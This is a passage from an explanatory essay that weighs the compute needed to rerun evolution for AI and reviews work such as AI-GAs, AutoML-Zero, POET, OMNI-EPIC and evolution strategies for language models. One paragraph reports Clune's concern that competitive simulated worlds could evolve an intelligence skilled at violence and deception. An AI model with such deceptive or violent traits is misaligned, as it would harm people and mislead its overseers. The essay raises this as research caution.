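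| Estimate | What it counts | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end as printed | 10^25 neurons | 3 × 10^38 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end recalculated | 10^25 neurons | 3 × 10^41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, high end | 10^25 neurons | 4 × 10^51 |
| Cotra | 10^21 nematodes | 10^41 |
| Erdil | sunlight, with discounts | 10^45 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt | sunlight at human efficiency | 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 |

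All of these figures are estimates for a single successful run, and they exclude any planets where evolution failed. The remaining calculations use 10^41, a convenient figure near the low end of the range.

### Training runs and electricity

Ahuja and Schmidt cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. The world's nematodes perform that much computation in about two seconds, according to Cotra's figures. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which the company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which the nematodes would perform in about 50 seconds.

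Cotra finds this encouraging. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, which corresponds to a hundredth of a second of evolution. If engineers were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt take the same kind of comparison as a reason to doubt that FLOP are a sensible unit for measuring what evolution did. Either way, the comparison gives little support to premise 5, because engineers trained these systems mainly by gradient descent, on networks that people had designed, and often with large amounts of human-produced data. The systems' success suggests that engineers can do better than evolution, which bears on premise 3 instead.

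The gap between 5 × 10^26 and 10^41 is a little over 14 orders of magnitude. If the largest training runs grew fivefold every year, they would reach 10^41 in about 20 years, which suggests that a brute-force rerun of evolution might be possible in the 2040s. Starting from a newer run ten times the size of Grok 4 would bring the date forward by less than a year and a half.

The electricity required makes it very hard to believe that anyone could perform 10^41 FLOP to rerun evolution. Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022 and widely used for training, performs about 10^15 low-precision operations per second on 700 watts, or roughly 10^12 FLOP per joule after some allowance for cooling and idle time. Newer chips are several times more efficient, which makes little difference here. At the H100's efficiency, 10^41 FLOP would take 10^29 joules, equal to about 25,000 years of all the sunlight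 the Earth absorbs, or close to a billion years of the world's present electricity production.

Chips will improve, of course. If their efficiency doubled every two years for 20 years, it would rise about a thousandfold, and the bill would fall to 10^26 joules, or 25 years of the planet's sunlight. There is also a floor. At room temperature, Landauer's principle sets a minimum of 3 × 10^-21 joules per erased bit. With Erdil's 100 to 1,000 erasures per FLOP, a perfect computer of the ordinary kind would still need 3 × 10^22 joules or more, which is about 300 years of present electricity production. (Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle go lower, but nobody has built a useful one.)

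So the fivefold growth has to stop well before 10^41 FLOP. If chips became a thousand times more efficient and a single run used as much electricity as the world now generates in a year, it could perform about 10^35 FLOP. The remaining six orders of magnitude would have to come from something other than hardware and money.

A count of FLOP leaves out a limit on speed, which is that each generation has to live before the next one can. To simulate a billion years in one year, the computer must run a billion times faster than life. A neuron fires in roughly a millisecond, which the computer would have to simulate in a picosecond, but the clock in a fast processor ticks only once every few hundred picoseconds. Even with a single update per simulated second, every update would have to finish within a few ticks, and adding more processors does not speed up steps that must happen in sequence. A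 faithful rerun in a year is out of reach for any likely computer, however large. The search would need far fewer generations than evolution had, or much shorter lives.

### What a designed search could leave out

Serious proponents of the argument don't want to rerun evolution exactly. Shulman and Bostrom describe several ways natural selection was wasteful in producing intelligence, mostly because it wasn't directed at that goal. Intelligence has drawbacks, such as a brain that uses a lot of energy and a slow childhood, and selection favours it only where the benefits are larger. In a very dangerous environment, animals die before they can benefit from learning. Much selection went into arms races between parasites and immune systems. Mutations that had always been lethal kept appearing, and evolution had no way to use the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects.

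An engineer could avoid most of this by scoring candidates directly on mental abilities, with tests that get harder in small steps. If the population got stuck, the engineer could notice and change how widely it explored. Cotra adds that fitness in nature is very noisy, because a clever animal may be unlucky, whereas a well-designed test could measure the relevant behaviour cleanly.

The estimates count only neurons, so they already exclude the roughly three billion years of life before neurons evolved. Skipping the evolution of metabolism therefore would not lower them further.

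Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all anyone knows, the other savings could reduce the computation by 5 orders of magnitude, or 10, or 25. A better estimate is hard to make because of the fitness landscape.

Cotra points out that the number of animals depends on how many an ecosystem can support, which has nothing to do with saving computation, so the population was probably far larger than necessary. If an engineer simulated a billion worms instead of 10^21, and the smaller population needed no more generations, the computation would fall by 12 orders of magnitude. That assumption is roughly right on a smooth fitness landscape, because picking the best of 10^21 candidates supplies only about 70 bits of information, and picking the best of a billion already supplies 30. But if several mutations have to occur together before any of them helps, a population a trillion times smaller would need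 about a trillion times as many generations to produce an individual with all of them, and the engineer would save nothing. The saving could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 12 orders of magnitude, depending on the shape of the fitness landscape, which is unknown.

The computation required also depends on how long each candidate is tested. A human generation lasts about 25 years, or 8 × 10^8 seconds, so judging each candidate after one hour would reduce the computation by five orders of magnitude. Shulman and Bostrom think that a good test could take much less computation than simulating a brain for a whole lifetime. But part of what makes people intelligent is that they can keep learning difficult things for years, and an hour may be too short to detect that. Cotra thought developers might plausibly have to observe anything from a second to several years of behaviour to get one useful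 training signal, and called this the biggest uncertainty in the estimates for neural networks.

A third possibility is to start the rerun later. The last two million years of human evolution involved perhaps 10^7 individuals at a time, each with a brain performing 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 6 × 10^35 FLOP in all. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of Cotra's total. Somebody who already had a program as capable as an ape could skip nearly all of the computation in that total, although building the program might well be most of the work.

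It helps to see what savings of 5, 10 and 25 orders of magnitude would leave:

| Savings | From 10^41 FLOP | From 4 × 10^51 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5 orders of magnitude | 10^36 | 4 × 10^46 |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 10^31 | 4 × 10^41 |
| 25 orders of magnitude | 10^16 | 4 × 10^26 |

If the starting estimate is 10^41 FLOP, saving 5 orders of magnitude is not enough, because the search would still use about 9,000 years of the world's electricity on today's chips, or nine years' worth on chips a thousand times more efficient. Saving 10 orders of magnitude would leave 10^31 FLOP, which would take only about a month of the world's electricity on today's chips. Saving 25 would leave 10^16 FLOP, which one H100 can do in ten seconds. If a search that small were easy to set up, somebody would probably have stumbled on it by now. Savings on that scale are only credible from the top of the range,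 where they would reduce the computation to about the amount used to train Grok 4. But the top of the range assumes that each neuron needs a very detailed simulation, which an engineer would be unlikely to choose.

Premise 5 is therefore plausible only if there is reason to expect that the computation can be reduced by at least about six orders of magnitude. Shulman and Bostrom give good reasons to expect some reduction, but no numerical estimates. Large reductions are most plausible where the fitness landscape is smooth, which is also where intelligence would have been easy to evolve.

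### The cost of a world to live in

The estimates so far count only the computation needed to run brains. Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that a brain also needs something to perceive and act on. To train AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, its developers had to simulate the board as well as the player. A rerun of evolution would likewise have to simulate the surroundings that made each neuron fire when it did, which the physical world supplied the first time.

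Sempere was unsure how large an error came from leaving out the environment. His low-end example was the computer game Minecraft, which runs on hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. His high-end example was an Earth-sized planet with a realistic atmosphere, and he noted that a planned supercomputer of 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s would be used only for weather and climate. He credits Misha Yagudin, who reviewed the post, with the point that adding 10 percent to the computation would matter little in such a rough estimate, while missing a factor of ten would be a mistake and missing a factor of 10^10 would be a disaster.

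Ahuja and Schmidt multiplied some of these figures by the length of evolution. Running the Minecraft hardware for a billion years would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and running the machine behind an older simulation of the global atmosphere would take 4 × 10^29. The second figure is too high even for simulating the atmosphere, since the machine took only about 25 minutes to simulate a day. Both figures are negligible next to 10^41. Even running the weather supercomputer for that long would add only about 2 × 10^33.

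But a Minecraft world does not contain 10^21 animals, and a model of the atmosphere does not include soil for worms to crawl through. A reply to Sempere shows how much the number of animals matters. If brains take 10^25 FLOP/s, the environment could take another 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s without noticeably changing the estimate. That is about 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre of the Earth's surface, or roughly one good graphics card for every patch of ten metres by ten. This seems enough for a detailed landscape, but divided among 10^21 worms it is only about 4,000 FLOP/s each. Giving every worm the equivalent of a modest graphics card, at 10^11 FLOP/s, would raise the total to 10^48 FLOP.

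| Environment, over a billion years | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| One Minecraft world | 5 × 10^27 |
| The global atmosphere | up to 4 × 10^29 |
| Good graphics for every hundred square metres of the Earth | 4 × 10^40 |
| A modest graphics card for every worm | 10^48 |
| Every atom in living things and their surroundings | 10^60 |

The last row comes from a more radical version of the objection. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* disputes that Cotra's figure is an upper bound. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarize it, the paper argues that evolution acted on DNA and whole bodies, so a safe upper bound has to include the molecules. The estimate multiplies 10^10 people by 10^28 atoms each, then by a million for other organisms and the environment, and allows one operation per atom per second. Ahuja and Schmidt think one operation is far too few, and they are surely right, because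 programs that simulate molecules advance in steps of about a femtosecond, or 10^15 steps per simulated second. On this view, rerunning evolution will never be possible.

Few people in the debate think the environment must be simulated atom by atom. Cotra expected the environment to take much less computation than the agent in it, and there is some support for this in practice. In the video games that researchers use for training, the game and the player take roughly similar amounts of computation. Other replies to Sempere point out that programs can learn a great deal from text, which takes almost no computation to supply, or from playing against copies of themselves, as later versions of AlphaGo did. In self-play, the opponent is the difficult part of the environment, and it improves along with the player without extra computation.

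These replies are good answers to the question of how people will actually build human-level AI, but they are weaker as a defence of the argument from evolutionary algorithms. That argument was attractive because evolution had already shown that a certain amount of selection is enough, at least for animals in a rich world full of other evolving animals. Using a chess-like game or a pile of text instead makes it a different search, with an unknown chance of success. A program also cannot try something out in fixed text and see what happens. And the line between brain and environment is less clean than the estimates suggest, because cells other than neurons also process information, such as those of the immune system. Estimates that count only neurons treat all of that processing as part of the environment, and then assume that the environment takes little computation to simulate.

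Shulman and Bostrom would answer that nature was probably not the best place to evolve intelligence. An artificial environment could reward abstract reasoning and general problem-solving instead of fast reflexes or superb eyesight, and it could take far less computation to run than a copy of the natural world. This seems likely, but the designer has to know what to put in the environment. Avida's world took very little computation, but it worked only because the researchers knew which simpler functions to reward. Nobody has a list of such functions for general intelligence, and a designer who leaves out most of the natural world to save computation could easily leave out some of the steps toward intelligence too.

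## Attempts to evolve general intelligence from simple beginnings

Nobody has a list of the steps towards intelligence, so one option is to have a computer search for them. In *AI-GAs* (2019), Jeff Clune, a computer scientist then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, proposed doing this for nearly every part of an intelligent machine. An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would start from a few simple ingredients and produce general AI by itself. Clune thought this approach was more likely than ordinary research to produce general AI first, though he was very unsure.

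### Three searches in place of a design

The programme has three parts, and each replaces something that researchers mostly do by hand:

- a search for architectures, meaning the way a neural network's parts connect to one another
- a search for learning algorithms, the rules by which a network changes with experience
- a search for training environments, including the tasks, their order and the rewards

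These outer searches can be slow and wasteful as long as they produce something that learns quickly. Evolution, for example, was very slow but produced brains that can learn from a few examples.

Clune argues that most AI researchers are on a "manual" path, discovering the components of intelligence one at a time and leaving the work of combining them for later. He lists more than fifty possible components, calls the list very partial, and points out that a component that works well with some of the others may fail with the rest. The most ambitious combinations he knew of had about six to thirteen components. He also cites the history of computer vision, in which programmers first wrote systems by hand, then designed only the visual features and let a program learn how to use them. From about 2012 they let networks learn the whole task from images, which worked better. He expects that learning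 systems will also come to be learned rather than designed by hand.

His other reason is that this is "the only approach that we are certain can work", because it worked on Earth. Earth's history shows only that evolution can produce intelligence. Expecting a second run to succeed with reasonable resources also requires premise 2, that intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce.

Clune accepts that natural evolution took "unfathomable amounts of computation" and says the goal is to get its results without a planet-sized computer. He predicts that understanding what environments contributed to evolution will reduce the computation needed by orders of magnitude, but he doesn't estimate how many. Starting from 10^41 FLOP, the search would need a reduction of at least six orders of magnitude. He also concedes that the manual path has the advantage while computation is scarce.

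Jeff Clune objects to calling his programme of AI-generating algorithms (AI-GAs) evolutionary, because gradient descent or some other method could run the outer search. So if somebody built an AI-GA, it would not necessarily show that genetic algorithms were the way to produce general intelligence.

### Evolving a learning algorithm

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, searched for an architecture and a learning algorithm at the same time by evolving programs with three functions. One sets up the memory, another makes a prediction, and the last adjusts the memory after receiving the right answer. In the main experiment, all three start empty. The programs are built from 65 school-mathematics operations, such as adding two numbers, taking a sine or multiplying a matrix by a vector. None of the 65 computes derivatives, so gradient descent would have to evolve as well.

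The loop works much as in the eight-bit example, but each parent is the best of ten randomly chosen programs, and each child replaces the oldest program. Mutation inserts, deletes or changes instructions. Real and colleagues also tried crossover, but their preliminary versions of it did not help.

They began with an easier test, in which small "teacher" networks generated the data. They fixed the length of each function and allowed only operations that appear in a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. When the fitness function used a single task, the winning program had the teacher's parameters written into its code. When it used many tasks, up to about 100, each with a different teacher, no fixed set of parameters would work for all of them, and the program that evolved could learn the parameters by backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients. This is impressive,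 but the researchers had removed almost everything that backpropagation does not need. Even so, good programs were rare. On linear regression, a much simpler problem, only about one random program in ten million beat the standard method.

The main experiment used nearly the whole list of operations. The tasks were to tell apart two kinds of small picture, such as cats and trucks, using compressed versions. Each experiment ran on 10,000 processor cores for five days. Real and colleagues report speeds of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each core, so if those speeds held throughout, each experiment tried between 9 × 10^12 and 4 × 10^13 programs, roughly a million times as many as an average population tested in Avida.

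In 13 of 20 experiments, the evolved program did better than a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. The researchers then tested the best one on full-size images:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Best evolved program | 84.1% |
| Two-layer network trained by gradient descent | 82.2% |
| Logistic regression | 77.7% |

Random guessing would score about 50 percent. The evolved program also beat the two-layer network on three other collections of images, by between 0.4 and 3 percentage points. Its most useful technique was to add up the parameters from every training step and predict with the total. Without this, its accuracy fell by 4.1 points. It also multiplied inputs together, scaled its gradients to a fixed length and added noise to the images. People had already invented very similar versions of all these techniques.

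The comparison was fair in that the hand-designed methods got as much computation for tuning as the evolved program had used in total. But people had to retune the constants for the larger images, and in some evolved programs they had to find and replace calculations that gave a good value only by coincidence. The search space also had no loops, so a deeper network would need to evolve one layer at a time. It could not express convolution, the reuse of one small filter across a whole image, which the best image classifiers of the time relied on.

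About 10^13 trials therefore produced a modest improvement on a very small network, and each trial took less than a thousandth of a second. If each candidate instead needed an hour of testing at 10^15 FLOP/s, the rate assumed earlier for a human brain, the same number of trials would take nearly 4 × 10^31 FLOP. At the efficiency of an H100, that would use about four months of the world's electricity. The total is far less than 10^41 FLOP, but nobody knows whether 10^13 trials would be anywhere near enough.

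### Evolving the problems along with the solutions

Clune considers the search for environments the hardest part of the programme. He thinks the obvious method, defining intelligence, measuring it, and rewarding environments that produce more of it, would fail. He borrows an example from the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman. Someone who tried to breed intelligence from bacteria by giving them IQ tests would learn nothing, because every candidate would fail until one was about as clever as a child.

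A score can also steer a search away from the work that would achieve its goal. An engineer paid to heat food faster would probably not have worked on radar, although the microwave oven came out of radar research. Clune instead proposes open-ended search, which has no fixed final goal and keeps generating new problems as well as solutions. Natural evolution worked this way, with gazelles creating a niche for cheetahs, and cheetahs creating one for the microbes that live inside them.

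Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tried this on a small scale, with Clune and Stanley as senior authors. POET keeps up to 20 pairs. Each pair consists of an obstacle course and a neural network that controls a two-legged walker in a flat, two-dimensional world. Eight numbers describe a course: the ranges of stump height, gap width and step height, the number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. The program starts with level ground and a random network, and then repeats three operations:

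1. **Mutation.** Every so often, it copies courses on which the walker already scores at least 200 and changes some of their numbers. It keeps a new course only if a walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which excludes courses that are hopeless or trivial. It gives priority to courses unlike the earlier ones, and drops the oldest when there are too many.
2. **Optimisation.** It improves each walker on its own course with an evolution strategy. This tests 512 slightly altered copies of the network and moves the parameters towards the copies that scored well.
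3. **Transfer.** It tries out walkers from the other courses, and if one of them beats the resident walker, it takes over.

One early walker shows why transfer matters. It learned to shuffle along level ground in a crouch, which worked well enough that it never learned to stand. A copy went to a new course with stumps, where crouching made it stumble, and over several hundred rounds it learned to stand up and jump. At round 1,175, the upright walker returned to the level course and replaced the crouching one. With the same amount of further training, the crouching walker reached a score of 309 and the upright walker 349.

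The researchers then used the same evolution strategy to train new walkers directly on courses that POET had created and solved. A walker earns points mainly for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. To solve a course, it must reach the end with at least 230 points.

| Course | Best of five direct attempts | POET |
|---|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 | over 230 |
| Rough ground | 39.6 | over 230 |
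| High stumps | 13.6 | over 230 |
| Very large steps | 24.0 | over 230 |
| Gaps and stumps on rough ground | 19.2 | over 230 |

The directly trained walkers learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling. Wang and colleagues also tried a curriculum that started on level ground and made the course harder in small steps until it matched the target. Walkers trained this way often solved the easiest of three classes of difficult course but did not match POET on the harder two. With transfer switched off, POET solved no courses in the hardest class.

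These results are good evidence that a varied set of problems can get a search past places where it would otherwise get stuck, but they do not show that POET can solve any course it is given. The researchers chose the test courses from among POET's own successes, which is a small version of survivorship bias, and they say that POET is not guaranteed to reach a particular target. The budgets also favoured POET. The curriculum got as many optimisation steps as POET had used on the ancestors of the target course, but POET's steps on other branches did not count. A full run could use about 500,000 steps, compared with 16,000 for each direct attempt. More steps would probably not have helped walkers that had settled into standing still, but finding the successful routes took much more computation than the comparison suggests.

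### Why artificial worlds run out of novelty

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that POET will stop producing anything new once its walkers can handle every course that the eight numbers can describe. Researchers in artificial life, who build virtual worlds for programs to evolve in, have had this problem for decades. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time. Parasites that used their neighbours' copying code soon evolved, followed by hosts that could resist them. But the early burst of invention did not last, and the programs never evolved anything like an animal's range of abilities.

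Perhaps these worlds were too small and ran too briefly. AutoML-Zero gives this explanation some support. In a simplified version of the experiment, the search beat a plain neural network in none of 100 runs on 10 processors, 10 of 100 runs on 100 processors, and 16 of 30 runs on 1,000 processors. But those runs used several improvements to the search, such as skipping duplicate programs and sharing good ones between processors. Without the improvements, none of the 30 runs on 1,000 processors succeeded. AutoML-Zero also had a fixed goal that it had not yet reached, so its results are weak evidence about a world where evolution has levelled off.

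Clune blames the environment. In nearly all of these worlds, researchers fix everything except the organisms and hope that an arms race between them will drive further progress. Playing Go against itself can make a program extremely good at Go, but it will never teach the program to drive or write poetry. Similarly, an Avida program that performs all nine rewarded functions has little left to gain except speed.

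Hughes and colleagues describe a more recent example, an agent called AdA, which DeepMind trained on a set of 25 billion possible tasks in a virtual 3D world. AdA learned through reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error guided by rewards. Its gains in new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. A larger network and a larger set of tasks each helped it cope with a wider range of situations.

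A third possibility is that the worlds lack a mechanism that nature has. Hughes and colleagues cite four conditions that Soros and Stanley proposed in 2014 as necessary for evolution to continue indefinitely. Organisms must meet some minimum standard before they can reproduce, and new organisms must create new ways to meet it. Organisms must also decide for themselves how to interact with the world, and the way the program encodes them must not limit their complexity. POET failed on the hardest courses without transfer, which shows that one missing mechanism can make a large difference, although transfer is not one of the four conditions.

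Which explanation is right matters a great deal for premise 5, the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the selection that produced us. Faster machines would solve the problem if the worlds only lack computation, but would only reach the plateau sooner if the environment or the mechanism is at fault. AdA fits the second case better, since Hughes and colleagues think that with ten times the computation it would almost certainly no longer count as open-ended. But the explanations are hard to separate, because a richer world usually takes more computation to run.

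Clune adds that slow progress may be a poor guide to what comes next, because someone might combine the right ingredients with enough computation and get a sudden jump in ability, after years in which the same computation had achieved little. He thinks this is unlikely soon and expects to see signs beforehand, but he regards it as a danger particular to this approach. He also warns that a world of ruthless competition could produce an intelligence skilled at violence and deception, since those traits help organisms win.

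### Novel, but also learnable

"Keeps producing novelty" is a vague standard, and random noise would seem to meet it. Hughes and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, offer a definition that excludes noise. Imagine an observer who watches a system produce a sequence of items and tries to predict the later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

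- **Novelty:** for every t and every later item T, there is a still later item T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). Whatever the observer knows now, harder surprises are on the way.
- **Learnability:** for any item T, the error ℓ(t, T) falls as t grows. Seeing more of the history always helps.

A television that shows static fails the first condition, because the observer soon learns the overall pattern of the noise and then has nothing left to learn. A television that keeps switching to unrelated random channels fails the second, because watching the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one. Whether something is open-ended also depends on the observer. A series of new aircraft designs could be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which could not learn from it, or for a sufficiently advanced alien, which would find nothing new in it.

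Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman intelligence must be open-ended for human observers, because it has to keep making discoveries that people can learn from. A model trained on a fixed collection of text is not open-ended, since an observer who had learned the collection would eventually stop being surprised by the model. They don't think a bigger collection would solve this efficiently, because people rarely write down the whole process that led to an invention. They think a system would do better to form hypotheses, test them and collect its own data as it goes. They cite a 2022 paper by Jiang and colleagues for the idea that a system should learn what data to learn from.

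This argument supports the claim that open-endedness is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. AlphaGo counts as open-ended under the definition because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that they could learn from, yet it only plays Go. Clune makes the same point with the example of an algorithm that endlessly invents new music. Hughes and colleagues also predicted that improvement from scaling up training on passive data alone would "soon plateau". Later progress does not cleanly test this prediction, because developers have also trained their models by reinforcement learning.

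### Letting a language model write the environments

If eight numbers are too few to describe an interesting world, a natural step is to describe worlds in a programming language. The difficulty is that almost all possible worlds are useless for learning, and many of the rest are dull, such as a thousand versions of kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different spots. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, use a large language model to choose among them, on the grounds that it has picked up a sense of what people find interesting from human writing. (Clune is a senior author of this paper too.)

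The system keeps an archive of tasks that agents have learned or failed to learn. The language model takes a group of similar tasks from the archive and describes a new one in words, such as crossing a rainbow-coloured bridge with gaps and moving segments. It then writes code for the world, the reward and the test of success. If the code does not run, the model gets up to five attempts to repair it. Another check compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it adds nothing interesting.

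An agent then trains on the task by reinforcement learning, starting from the network that solved the most similar earlier task. If the agent fails, the model can make the task easier. In one case an agent failed to get through a field of obstacles, so the next version of the task had fewer.

In its longest runs, the system wrote a wide variety of tasks over 200 rounds, but no agent attempted them. To save computation, Faldor and colleagues assumed that agents would solve every task. They also trained agents in five shorter runs. In the one they describe in detail, agents learned 16 tasks and failed at 6. These counts may not be exact, because the code that checks whether an agent has succeeded agreed with human judges only 72.7 percent of the time.

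Removing either the archive or the request for interesting tasks made the tasks significantly less varied. With the full system, the number of new, interesting tasks that agents solved was still rising when the short runs ended. But a language model also decided which tasks counted as interesting, so this number partly reflects agreement between the system and a similar model.

OMNI-EPIC's worlds are not limited by eight numbers, as POET's were, but they all still run in a single physics simulator. OMNI-EPIC also doesn't start from simple beginnings, because it uses a language model to judge what is worth trying, and that model learned from a vast amount of human writing, which exists only because human intelligence had already evolved. This may be an excellent way to reduce the computation needed, and it might work where Tierra did not. But if it led to general AI, that would be little evidence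 that blind selection could do the same from scratch, as the argument from evolutionary algorithms requires.

None of these experiments has come close to producing an agent with general abilities. POET's walkers can only walk, and each specialises in its own course. The best AutoML-Zero program learns to sort pictures into two groups. AdA is the broadest single agent, since it can adapt to unfamiliar tasks within its virtual world, but this ability comes from reinforcement learning, not evolution. OMNI-EPIC trains a separate agent for each task, and its robot has six possible actions, including doing nothing. Faldor and colleagues suggest training a single agent on all the environments, which would be a better test of whether an ever-growing set of problems produces general ability.

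## Evolutionary search combined with neural networks and language models

OMNI-EPIC used a language model to identify problems worth learning. Much recent evolutionary work also uses knowledge from a trained network, in one of two ways. Some researchers randomly change the parameters of a trained network and use the scores of the changed versions to improve it. Others have a language model propose changes to programs and use an automatic test to pick the best. How much these results support the argument from evolution depends on how much of the success came from the search rather than from what the network had already learned.

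### Evolving the parameters of a network

POET improved its walkers with an evolution strategy. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, set out the version that later work on large networks builds on. The program makes n copies of a network with parameters θ. To each copy i it adds a list of random numbers εᵢ, multiplied by a small number σ, and then it runs the copy to get a score Fᵢ. The new parameters are

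θ_new = θ + α · (1/(nσ)) · (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ)

where α sets the size of the step. Suppose there is only one parameter, σ is 0.1, and there are two copies with ε equal to +1 and −1. If they score 12 and 8, the sum is 12 − 8 = 4, and dividing by nσ = 0.2 gives 20. This is just the slope of the score between the two copies. With α at 0.001, the parameter goes up by 0.02. With a million parameters, the same formula estimates a million slopes at once, though very noisily.

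Every copy contributes to a single new parent in proportion to its score, and none survives into the next round, unlike in the genetic algorithm on eight-bit strings. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) prove that for a broad class of problems the update approaches an ordinary gradient step as the number of parameters d grows, provided that σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. So on large networks an evolution strategy can amount to gradient descent by sampling. When it does, its successes are weak evidence that populations can cross the gaps that stop gradient descent.

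*The Evolution Strategies Paradox: Better Models from Worse Perturbations* (2026) reports that a model can improve even when its randomly changed copies all perform worse than it does. The effect appeared when a language model with 7 billion parameters learned small Sudoku puzzles, and when a network of 60,000 parameters learned from scratch to recognise handwritten digits. One likely explanation is that, because of the curvature of the landscape, random changes of the same size all do roughly the same damage. The copies can then all be worse than their parent, while the differences between them still indicate the direction of improvement. The one-parent algorithm described earlier would reject all of these copies.

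In 2017 the main attraction of evolutionary search was speed. If the computers all have the same lists of random numbers, each one only has to send out a single score, so the work is easy to spread across many machines. Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk in 11 hours on one 18-core machine, and in 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. On six simpler control tasks, their method needed between 0.3 and 7.9 times as much practice to match a gradient-based form of reinforcement learning. With about the same computation, it did better than another gradient-based method on 23 of 51 Atari games and worse on the other 28.

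These networks started from random parameters, so they inherited no knowledge from earlier training. They did benefit from human design. In some games, the altered copies tended to take the same action whatever was on the screen, until the researchers added a step that made the network more sensitive to small changes in the picture. And in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must get through a long series of moves before earning any points, the evolved network scored zero. (The gradient-based method scored 53, which is hardly better.)

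### Fine-tuning language models without gradients

For several years almost nobody used evolution strategies on large language models, because searching billions of parameters using only scores seemed hopeless. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used them for fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular task. They adjusted every parameter of seven models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and needed only 30 copies per round. According to Qiu and colleagues, earlier experiments on far smaller networks had used 10,000 or more, though Sarkar and colleagues put the largest population in the 2017 work at 1,440.

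The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The main baseline was GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that has the model answer each question several times, then uses gradients to make the better-than-average answers more likely. The evolution strategy raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points across the seven models, compared with 21.4 for GRPO.

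That advantage did not hold up well. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same implementation of the evolution strategy with a different implementation of GRPO. They tested two models on four sets of problems, and GRPO came out ahead in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by a few points. Both groups tested the same two models on Countdown:

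| Model | GRPO, 2025 | Evolution strategy, 2025 | GRPO, 2026 | Evolution strategy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 14.8% | 37.3% | 56.4% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion parameters | 13.0% | 16.8% | 37.6% | 15.2% |

GRPO's score nearly quadrupled on one model and nearly tripled on the other, while the evolution strategy's score changed much less. The groups may have measured accuracy differently, but much of the evolution strategy's original advantage probably came from how Qiu and colleagues ran GRPO, even though they tuned its settings separately for each model.

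Abdi and colleagues also found that the evolution strategy damaged abilities the model already had. As training on Countdown continued, accuracy on a test of common-sense reasoning fell about 10 percent from its peak, whereas with GRPO it stayed stable. After 500 rounds, the evolution strategy had moved the parameters about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, instead attribute the loss to training too long on too few examples. They found that only a small share of the parameter changes, the larger ones, affected performance on the task, and that with suitable training settings the models kept most of their other abilities.

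Ba and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of computation and measured how often a model got at least one right answer in a given number of tries. GRPO produced larger gains on a single try, but the evolution strategy did better on average with 16 or 32 tries. After training on easy problems, the GRPO-trained model did worse than the original model at both 16 and 32 tries in 15 of 18 comparisons. In those cases, the original model could already find the right answer given enough tries, and GRPO had made it more reliable on some questions but unable to answer others.

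### Populations of a million

Unlike Qiu, Sarkar and colleagues used an enormous population. Memory had been the obstacle, because each copy needs its own random numbers, 16 million of them for a single table of 4,000 by 4,000 parameters. Their method, EGGROLL, builds the table of changes by multiplying a column of 4,000 random numbers by a row of 4,000, so it needs only 8,000. The copies can then share most of their arithmetic. For models with a billion parameters and large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster than the plain method.

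EGGROLL has been used to fine-tune language models with up to 14 billion parameters. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 35 percent on Countdown with EGGROLL and 23 percent with GRPO, given the same hardware and time. After 12 hours on 32 graphics processors, the largest model improved from 13 to 30 percent on one set of competition mathematics problems and from 7 to 33 percent on another. On Qwen models, however, EGGROLL and GRPO performed about equally. Which method works better seems to depend heavily on the model, the hardware and how carefully each method is tuned.

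EGGROLL also trained a language model from random parameters, which is closer to what the argument from evolution requires. The small, six-layer model predicted text one character at a time. With a population of 1,048,576, it needed 3.40 bits to encode each byte of new text, compared with 8 for a model that had learned nothing. A different kind of network of similar dimensions, trained by gradient descent on equally large batches of text, needed 3.58. But training the evolved model took about 180 times as many hours of processor time. The model also learned to predict human writing, so people still supplied what it learned from.

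### How little the search has to supply

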